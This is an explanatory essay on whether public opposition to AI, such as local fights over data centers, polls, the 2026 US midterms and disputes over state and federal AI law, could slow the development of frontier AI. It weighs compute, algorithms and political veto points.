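# Public backlash and political opposition as a brake on AI progress

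## What it would mean for public opposition to slow AI

Public opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) includes residents fighting data centers near their homes, unions bargaining over automation, voters backing candidates who promise to rein in the industry, and activists who want work on the most advanced systems to stop. In the November 2026 US elections, Texas, Georgia and Ohio elected governors opposed to data centers, and voters approved 38 local measures to restrict them, according to *Billones en juego*, the Argentine newspaper El Cronista's account of a Financial Times conference on AI.

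People can dislike a technology for decades without slowing it. Here, slowing AI means delaying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. A town can keep out a data center, or a company can withdraw an unpopular product, without delaying the next, more capable system. Whether opposition causes a delay depends on what developers need to build such systems and which of those needs the public can interfere with.

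### What frontier AI progress consists of

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier to three inputs: computing power, better algorithms and data. Computing power, or "compute", covers the chips, the software that runs them and the sites that house them. Better algorithms let developers get more performance out of the same chips. Data is the text, images and synthetic material developers use to train models. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and their training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

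Research staff and money belong on the list as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe AI development as a set of loops. Researchers, with growing help from existing AI systems, find better algorithms. Those algorithms and more compute yield more capable systems, which earn revenue and attract investors, whose money buys more compute. The estimates they collect put annual growth at roughly threefold for algorithmic efficiency, two- to threefold for staff at the leading companies, 3.3-fold for the world's AI chips and about threefold for revenue. Outside investors still fund most of the developers' spending, so the loop depends on investors' confidence as well as on sales.

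Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About 10 percent of that went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A developer short of compute therefore trains smaller models and finds better algorithms more slowly. It also has less compute for customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Growth on that scale requires land, grid connections and official approval.

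### Which inputs the public can reach

Compute is the easiest input to AI for outsiders to control. Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, points out in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Algorithms are much harder to control. To restrict research, a government might have to track individual scientists and interview them regularly, and it would lose sight of those who moved to an uncooperative country. A finished model is harder still to control, because people can copy the file and run it on a few chips, even if training it took tens of thousands.

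Barnett is referring to governments, and most of the public's influence does pass through them. Ordinary residents come closest to making the decision themselves in local land use. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that for the first time in twenty years residents control things that the large technology companies need: land, zoning and permits.

Reducing developers' revenue is a weaker and less direct way for the public to slow AI. Customers can decline to buy AI products, unions can obstruct the use of AI at work, and legislators can restrict products. Cunningham and colleagues expect that, if progress keeps requiring more compute, even minor frictions in deploying models would slow revenue and, in turn, further growth. But a developer with patient investors can keep building through a period of poor sales.

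### Delay, diversion and reshaping

A brake here is anything that makes frontier AI reach a given capability later than it otherwise would. Counting blocked projects cannot show on its own whether public opposition has this effect, because nobody can observe when AI would have reached that capability without the opposition. When opponents win a fight, they may delay AI development, divert it or reshape it, and only delay counts as a brake.

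Delay means that an input to frontier AI arrives late and nothing replaces it in the meantime. The clearest attempt at delay is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new permits or approvals. New York has adopted one for large new data centers, which lasts one year, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The moratorium postpones building in New York, but it postpones frontier AI only if the affected developers have no other site they can bring into use as quickly.

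Diversion means that opposition moves an activity to another place, firm or method without reducing its total. In October 2024 the Board of Aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from the town's permitted land uses, ending a $1.5 billion project (*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, 2026). If the developer built the same capacity in another county, the residents won but the national total did not change. Projects could also move to another country. The United States held almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) count political opposition among the constraints now tightening there, while Gulf states advertise energy and capital to developers.

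A compute shortage can also shift from some firms to others. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as recommendation systems. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. In a shortage, frontier developers could try to outbid the other users, who would then be hurt first.

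Opposition reshapes AI when it changes how people use it but not how fast developers improve it. In June 2018, after protests by its own staff, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon AI contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that at the time barred the design of AI for weapons. Neither step limited the chips or researchers Google could devote to more capable systems.

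Many opponents may only want data center projects changed rather than stopped. In *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), Brionté McCorkle of the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters described hostility to data centers as a proxy for worry about the cost of living. A developer that pays for its own power lines eases much of that worry and can still build at full size. El Cronista reports that more than 200 companies have signed a non-binding pledge, promoted by President Trump, to keep data centers' electricity costs off household bills.

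### The argument in five premises

The case that public opposition will slow frontier AI comes down to five claims.

1. Hostility to AI is wide and lasting. It crosses party and regional lines and survives the news cycle that set it off. On data centers the breadth is already there, with roughly 70 percent of each US party opposed in the polls that Garimella cites.
2. The hostility becomes salient and organized. Salience is how much an issue weighs in people's political choices, as distinct from which side they take. Someone may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and then vote on petrol prices.
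3. It reaches a veto point that controls an input to AI. A veto point is a place in a decision process where one body can stop or delay the outcome, such as a zoning board or a court. A school board that bans chatbots in class has a veto too, but over almost nothing that developers need for their next model.
4. Developers cannot get around the limit. It has to be a binding constraint: one that they cannot avoid at acceptable cost and that changes what they do.
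5. What is lost is large compared with AI's growth. A developer whose compute triples every year makes up a one-time loss of a tenth in about five weeks.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). The figures are illustrative, but a chain of individually likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Advocates and critics also tend to argue about different claims. Polls and election results are evidence of hostility and salience, but they are little evidence of whether developers have another way to get their compute.

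Georgia shows where the chain from public hostility to slower AI can break. Polls there show deep distrust of AI and data centers, and the issue was salient enough that voters chose a governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had promised an executive order to pause data center construction. It is less clear that this hostility has reached a usable veto point, since The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports doubt that the pause would survive in court. The industry has also benefited from veto points, as Republicans blocked attempts to suspend the state's tax breaks for data centers for two years. If the courts did uphold a pause, it would hit metro Atlanta, which leads the country in new data center construction, and developers would start looking at other states. If they found sites in time, Georgians would have the pause they voted for, but the pace of frontier AI would not change. Hostility that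 fails at the veto point, or that developers can get around, may still change a good deal in people's lives, but it does not slow AI progress.

Developers might also get around a shortage of compute by finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues provisionally calculate whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if compute and human staff stopped growing. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Algorithmic gains worth 2.7 times as much compute add about 6.5 points to the index. Unless each of those points raises research productivity by about 15 percent (one divided by 6.5), the next round of gains comes more slowly than the last. Their rough estimate for recent years is 9 percent, based on a fourfold speed-up claimed by Anthropic staff, which the economists consider too high. On these numbers, a freeze on compute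 would slow progress. But they stress that the inputs are very uncertain, and they think the productivity gain per point is rising. If it passes the threshold, control over land and power will matter less.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, the model predicts systems that can do month-long tasks in 2033, rather than 2029 as on the old trend. Financial limits, not public opposition, cause the slowdown in that scenario, and the model assumes that compute,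 rather than human or AI labor, limits the search for better algorithms. Still, it indicates that the kind of loss that matters is a lower rate of compute growth that persists for years.

### Two opposite expectations

One view is that opposition is already becoming a constraint. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe the sequence that Republicans and AI executives fear. Voters revolt over electricity bills, water and jobs, Democrats compete to impose restrictions, and Republicans back away from the industry. Fewer data centers then leave developers short of compute, and investors begin to doubt the spending. The column names candidates and orders to document the political steps, but the last two steps were still predictions when it appeared in August 2026.

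Fortune (2026) argued that objections raised in local government may each be reasonable, but a thousand of them add up to a national limit. Cunningham and colleagues, writing on the economics of acceleration, say that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that is technically feasible. They cite The Economist's count of at least 20 US data center projects that local pushback ended in the first three months of 2026. Garimella gives a reason to doubt that companies can overcome this opposition by offering more money. The industry needs data centers to prove AI's value, but it needs consent to build them and visible value to win that consent. Residents also see larger payments as a warning sign.

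The contrary view is that public opposition raises costs and moves construction elsewhere. Morgan Stanley's *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026) concluded that permitting, labor shortages and limited power could slow deployment but would not derail the expansion. The report advised clients on how to profit from a fall in AI shares, which is a reason for some caution. *AI Infrastructure's Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*, in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, ranks the backlash with land and power as a major constraint, but calls it concentrated and manageable for operators who treat it as a political problem. The cost of doing so looks small so far. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for communities near its data centers, while Goldman Sachs estimates US AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion.

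Construction figures seem to support this second view. Nearly six gigawatts of data center capacity came online in 2025, a record, and 2026 was on course to beat it, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). But a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the sites that opened in 2025 were approved before New York's moratorium or the November elections, and the record doesn't reflect the effects of either. Counts of cancelled projects, on the other hand, can overstate the effect of opposition. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, so some protests may block projects that nobody was about to build.

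## What the public thinks of AI, and how much it matters to voters

The first two of the five premises are that public hostility to AI is wide and lasting, and that it becomes salient. Polls from 2026 seem to conflict on salience. In NBC News's exit poll on November 3, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both figures can be right because the polls measured different things.

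### Four things a poll can measure

Polls can measure three different things about an issue: direction (whether someone is for or against it), intensity (how strongly they feel about it), and salience (how much weight it carries in their political choices). They can also ask whether the issue changed how someone voted. Politicians have the most reason to care about changed votes, but pollsters find them the hardest to measure because voters have to guess how they would have voted otherwise.

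In a Gallup survey of US adults from March 2 to 18, 2026, 71 percent opposed having a data center in their area to support AI, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Majorities in both parties were opposed, but 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. Attending hearings and bringing lawsuits take time and money, so how strongly people feel is a better guide to who will do these things than which side they are on. Gallup expects the strength of feeling to lead to local activism and legal challenges.

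Strong opposition can also grow while mild opposition stays about the same. Heatmap, a news company that covers energy and climate, asked registered voters four times in twelve months whether they would support a data center near their home. In August 2025, 43 percent supported it and 42 percent opposed it. A year later about 75 percent were opposed (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). Over that year the share strongly opposed rose from 24 to 61 percent, while the share somewhat opposed fell from 18 to 14 percent (Black Engineer, *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*, 2026).

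Whether voters support or oppose data centers depends on where they would be built. Lundry reports that in a Stockton University survey, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Local opposition is enough to fill a zoning hearing, but it is weak evidence that people would support a national limit on building.

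People can hold firm views on a policy issue even when it has little effect on how they vote. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many who wanted tougher treatment of the AI industry had evidently voted on other issues.

### How broad the opposition is

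Estimates of opposition to local data centers vary widely, partly because pollsters offer respondents different answer choices. Gallup found 71 percent opposed, and its four choices left only about 2 percent without an opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed adults during an overlapping period and found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favor and 30 percent on neither side (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If the two samples were otherwise alike, nearly four in five of those who took a side only in Gallup's poll opposed data centers. Gallup's 71 percent therefore includes many people with weak views.

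Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61 percent opposed local data centers and 14 percent supported them in its second survey, in the summer. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, reports that their August survey found 65 percent opposed. A Fox News poll with almost the same wording as Gallup's found 70 percent opposed. After the election, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave the lowest figure of the autumn.

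| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Opposed to a data center in their area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first survey | February 17 to March 20 | 1,330 adults | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2 to 18 | Adults | 71% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second survey | June 16 to July 19 | 1,320 adults | 61% |
| Heatmap, in NationofChange | August 8 to 13 | 2,045 registered voters | About 75% |
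| Researchers in Talking Points Memo | August | 1,000 adults | 65% |
| NBC News exit poll, in Lundry | November 3 | Midterm voters | 76% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 23 | Voters | 57% |

The drop from 76 percent to 57 percent in November is not good evidence that opposition fell, because different firms polled different people with differently worded questions. Poll results can be compared over time only when the same pollster repeats the same question.

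Opposition crosses party lines but is strongest among Democrats. Lundry reports that in the CBS News exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. If the gap widens, Democrats could campaign on the issue and make it matter more to voters, but opposition might no longer be as broad as the first premise requires.

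### How much the issue weighed on votes

NBC's 56 percent combines the 23 percent of voters who called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and the 33 percent who called them a "major" factor. *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (Reason magazine, 2026) said data centers had been "a top issue" for a majority of voters. The exit poll does not support that reading, because voters rated each issue without having to choose between them. AI and data centers ranked last of five issues, behind government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent). The five shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated almost four of the issues as crucial or major. The poll also combined AI and data centers in one item, so a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about losing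 a job to AI could both give it a high rating.

In late October, the polling firm TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording in a survey of 1,952 registered voters, split at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, only 33 percent said data centers had influenced their vote. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap can be attributed to the wording. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but the design would have shown the gap regardless of who paid.

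Few voters choose AI or data centers when they have to name their most important issue. Only 3 percent of TrueDot's respondents named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which listed 16 issues, 1 percent of voters picked AI as the biggest issue and 3 percent as the second biggest, while 29 percent put the cost of living first. A month earlier, in a poll published by Napolitan News (2026), 71 percent of 1,000 registered voters had said candidates' views on data centers would be very or somewhat important to their vote, but that question mentioned no other issue.

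Gallup (2026) asks people, without offering a list of answers, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the autumn 2026 readings of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, about 1 percent gave an answer in the category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, compared with 26 percent for government and 17 percent for inflation. This is a demanding test of concern about AI, since someone who blames data centers for a high power bill may well answer "inflation".

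A small share of voters can still decide a close election. Suppose the 3 percent who put data centers first split as the whole electorate does on local construction, roughly three to one against. If they would otherwise have divided evenly between the candidates, a candidate who opposed data centers would gain a lead of about 1.5 points. That is too small to account for Sherrod Brown's margin of about five points in the Ohio Senate race.

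Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo argue that opposition to data centers moved some voters toward Democrats. In their August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed local data centers planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with Democratic voting after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show which came first. Some voters may have turned to Democrats over data centers, while others may have turned against data centers because Democrats they already supported were campaigning on the issue.

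Low salience matters less at a zoning hearing or in a local referendum, where the data center is the only question. People who would never choose a senator over the issue can still vote a project down, so the low salience figures are compatible with November's lopsided local ballot results. In a race for Congress, data centers compete with prices, corruption and war. Low salience is more of an obstacle to national limits, which need legislators to spend time and political capital on the subject. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10 percent chose data centers, against 38 percent for the economy.

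AI may not stay near the bottom of voters' priorities. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, asked people to choose the most important issue from small sets and used their choices to rank 40 issues. AI ranked 30th in March 2026 but was gaining importance faster than any other issue the firm tracked, according to its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). The firm did the work for America Is All In, a climate coalition with a stake in the result.

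### What opponents object to

Most opponents of data centers give reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. When Gallup asked people in an April web survey to explain their view in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, with 18 percent each naming water and energy, and about one in five mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry at 23 percent, and 15 percent named harms from AI. In the Talking Points Memo research, 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry.

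Developers can address worries about bills and water without building less, for example by paying for a substation, but some of the anger is about control, which such payments cannot settle. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the facilities themselves. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry less about any specific thing AI was doing than about a world moving faster and slipping out of their control.

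Opinion of AI itself is also negative, but it has moved much less than opinion of data centers. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, while the share of people expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years stayed at 39 percent. Only 18 percent expected a good effect, and 43 percent gave neither answer. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI was also unchanged, at 68 percent. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that most respondents to a poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos had a negative view of AI.

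### People who use AI and still object to it

Public hostility to AI has grown alongside its use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone serves roughly a billion people, and people who dislike AI but keep using it still add to the demand that attracts investors. Hostility has therefore threatened developers' revenue less than the polls might suggest.

People who use AI more think better of it. Annenberg found that 54 percent of those who had not used it in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of those who had used it many times or almost every day. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more, and one survey cannot separate the two explanations. Opposition to a local data center was about the same in every group, so wider use might improve AI's reputation without making data center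 permits easier to get.

Even frequent users of AI have specific worries, according to Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys. Of the 13 areas of life the surveys asked about, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help than to harm, by 41 points. Pessimists led optimists by the most on privacy (63 points), followed by children's safety online (50 points) and jobs (46 points).

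### The trend, and opinion outside the United States

The longest available comparison of opinion on AI and jobs begins in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Ipsos found Americans split that month over whether the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, with 43 percent in favor and 42 percent against. In January 2026, 72 percent were in favor and 18 percent against, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. In February 2026, a Cygnal poll found that 62 percent of likely voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 9 percent expected the opposite.

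Public opinion turned against data centers later and faster. In Heatmap's polling, strong opposition rose 13 points in the six months to February 2026, 17 points in the next three months and 7 points in the three after that. The slower rise over the summer may mean that opposition was nearing its ceiling. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, found that concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026)). Inflation is still voters' top priority, as it has been in YouGov's issue tracking since 2022, Lundry notes.

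AI ranks low among national problems in other countries too. When Gallup asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most pressing problem, the most common answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety (*The World's Most Important Problem*, 2026). The survey cannot show whether American hostility to AI is unusual, because people in China or Germany could welcome or fear AI and still name jobs first.

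### What would show that the hostility lasts

Campaign advertising may have raised opposition in the autumn of 2026. If Heatmap's next few readings, with the same wording, stayed near 75 percent after the ads stopped, that would be good evidence that the change is more than an election-year effect. The evidence would be stronger if opposition stayed high even after electricity prices fell or a developer promised to cover local costs, because electricity bills are the leading worry.

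The Rainey Center, an advocacy group, reports that voters think better of data centers after hearing a statement about how the facilities recycle water, and that such messages have become more effective. These tests usually measure opinion right after people hear one side, so they tend to overstate what a company could achieve in a contested local campaign. But CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people claimed to know a lot about the facilities, so opinion may still be open to persuasion.

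Differences by age give some reason to expect the hostility to last. Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most opposed to local data centers, at 70 percent, compared with 57 percent of people aged 65 and over. If young adults keep that view, opposition will not fade as older voters die. The clearest sign that AI matters more to voters would be a rise in the share who name it when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, because respondents answer that question without prompting.

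Opposition to a local facility can last a long time. Gallup first asked about local nuclear plants in 2001. The highest opposition it has recorded is 63 percent, and opposition was still 53 percent in March 2026, when Gallup first asked about data centers.

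## How public opinion becomes a limit that binds

A majority in a poll has no legal force. For its view to limit AI developers, a legislator has to draft a rule, a legislature has to pass it and an executive has to sign it. Courts and higher levels of government have to leave the rule in place, and an agency has to enforce it. The rule must also restrict something developers need in order to build more capable systems.

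Most proposals fail before enactment. US state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A law can also fail after enactment. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. The state replaced it with a milder law based on notices before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

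### How often policy follows opinion

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a well-known attempt to measure whose opinions influence federal policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes and checked whether each change happened within four years. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, and scored the positions of interest groups.

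Gilens and Page found that middle-income support predicted policy outcomes when they looked at it alone. When they put middle-income people, the affluent and interest groups into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income support fell almost to zero (a coefficient of 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups). They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

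Bashir (2015) argued that this method can miss real influence. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people are closely correlated (0.78 even after Gilens and Page correct for survey error), so it is hard to tell from a regression which group's support mattered. Bashir tested the method on simulated data with known influence for each group. When he set middle-income influence at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials.

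He also found that middle-income people got the outcome they wanted on 47 percent of the 185 questions where the two groups took opposite sides. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rich nearly always win, but it doesn't prove that middle-income people have influence, because they were more likely to favor the status quo, and most proposed changes fail regardless of who supports them.

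Peter Enns, another political scientist, made a different objection in 2015. He argued that middle-income and affluent people usually support the same policies most, even when they differ in how strongly they support them. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore often adopt roughly the policies that middle-income people wanted. If he is right, unequal influence matters less for results, except on issues where the two groups rank the options differently.

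None of these objections removes the advantage of the status quo. In the Gilens and Page data, only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes happened, about one in three. Changes favored by at least 80 percent of middle-income people happened 47 percent of the time, and those with the same support among affluent people happened 52 percent of the time.

This inertia helps different sides in different AI disputes. A federal limit on training AI models requires a new law, so inertia helps the developers. When a company needs land rezoned for a data center, inertia helps the neighbors, because the company is the one seeking a change. Delay matters too, because a developer whose compute triples every year would have 81 times as much after the four years that Gilens and Page allowed for a policy to pass.

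State governments are closer to voters, but they don't reliably follow majorities either. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. Higher support made a state more likely to adopt a policy, yet state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both can be true if, for example, states tend to adopt a policy only once 65 percent of people want it. Policy matched opinion more often on prominent issues, which is why it matters that voters rank AI low among their priorities, even where large majorities want regulation.

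### Who pays, who benefits and who is paying attention

Majorities often lose because most of their members have little at stake. James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread across many. People with a lot to gain or lose organize, hire lobbyists and stay involved after news coverage fades. The examples below apply Wilson's categories to current disputes over AI.

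| | Benefits spread across many | Benefits concentrated on a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread across many** | Majoritarian politics, such as a public pension for everyone | Client politics, such as a federal ban on state AI laws that developers want |
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as safety rules for a handful of frontier developers | Interest-group politics, such as a data center that pays a landowner and disturbs the neighbors |

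Safety rules for frontier AI are the kind of policy the public finds hardest to win, because a few companies would bear the costs and know exactly what they are, while the benefits would be spread across everyone and hard to see. Wilson thought that such rules pass when a political entrepreneur, perhaps a legislator or a campaigner, turns scattered concern into pressure, often with the help of a scandal. In California that person was Scott Wiener, a state senator who wrote two successive bills on frontier AI.

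Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business influence depends on how much attention an issue gets. Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public ignored the subject, because politicians relied on managers' expertise and had nothing to gain from defying them. Those advantages shrank when voters started paying attention.

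AI has become a more prominent issue, but election campaigns can still say little about it. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) tied to two rival AI groups spent more than $50 million in the 2026 campaign, yet their advertisements largely avoided AI. Their strategists may have expected other issues to move more votes. Since both sides avoided the subject, that is a simpler explanation than an industry effort to keep it quiet.

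### The arithmetic of a federal law

A federal bill has to get past at least three veto points. It needs a majority in the House, usually 218 votes. In the Senate it needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate, because opponents can otherwise block a final vote with a filibuster. The president must then sign it, or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must override a veto.

Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027 and, by NBC News's estimate, 259 House seats (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, 2026). They will need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate and, if everyone votes, 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. This means 41 senators are enough to block a bill, or 34 if the president has vetoed it. Congress has overridden only 112 of the 2,599 vetoes since 1789, or about 4 percent (India TV, *US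 midterm elections 2026*, 2026).

The veto matters more for AI than the filibuster. President Trump's administration favors light regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to rule out heavier rules. Progressive groups want Democrats to abolish the filibuster on the first day of the new session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era* (2026), but the president could still veto bills. He could also veto bills passed through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets some tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority.

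The need for Republican votes also affects what a bill can contain. Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might have to change so much that it would attract a dozen or more. An AI bill that passes the Senate is therefore likely to be acceptable to much of the Republican caucus.

Gun background checks show that a policy can have broad public support and still not become law. Federal law requires licensed dealers to check buyers but exempts many private sales. Polls have found well over 80 percent of Americans in favor of closing that gap. In April 2013, four months after the killing of 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them. In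 2022, after another school shooting, Congress added some checks for buyers under 21 but did not make checks universal.

The 60-vote rule is only part of the explanation. Support in polls shrank when voters faced an actual proposal and a campaign against it. In 2016 Nevada voters approved expanded background checks by less than one percentage point, and Maine voters rejected them. Many opponents of gun control also vote on that issue alone, so a senator could have more to fear from this minority than from a mildly interested majority.

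AI differs from guns on this last point. Developers have money and a sympathetic president, but there is little sign that many voters choose candidates to protect data centers. Heatmap's polling on nearby data centers shows that opponents feel more strongly. A senator who votes to restrict AI may lose donors but probably faces fewer angry constituents than one who votes to restrict guns. The gun case is therefore good evidence about the power of Senate rules but weaker evidence about how senators would vote on AI.

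### Why Congress has not overridden the states

The veto points that make a federal AI law hard to pass also protect state AI laws. Congress would have to pass a law to broadly preempt, or override, states' powers. In the new Congress, Republicans alone would be 16 votes short of ending Senate debate on such a law and 42 short of a House majority.

Republicans failed to block state AI rules in 2025 even though they held both chambers of Congress. They put a ten-year ban on such rules into a reconciliation bill, which opponents could not filibuster because it needed only a simple majority. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators disliked the idea than that margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had led the effort for the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

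Wilson's grid helps explain the defeat. Preemption would bring large gains to a few developers and small losses to everyone else, which would normally make it client politics. But it would also take power away from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, who are well organized and include many Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors had urged Congress to drop the ban. The vote is strong evidence that state officials will defend their powers, but weaker evidence about public opinion on AI.

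Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In November 2025, Republicans were circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). No statute followed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

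In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power.

The White House can still stop a state bill through pressure, even without legal authority to override it. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a safety bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator in a Republican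 primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. His opposition to the White House evidently did not keep him from winning, though one primary cannot show that voters rewarded him for the bill.

Congress has moved toward narrower proposals. A bipartisan House draft in June paired federal rules with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the block.

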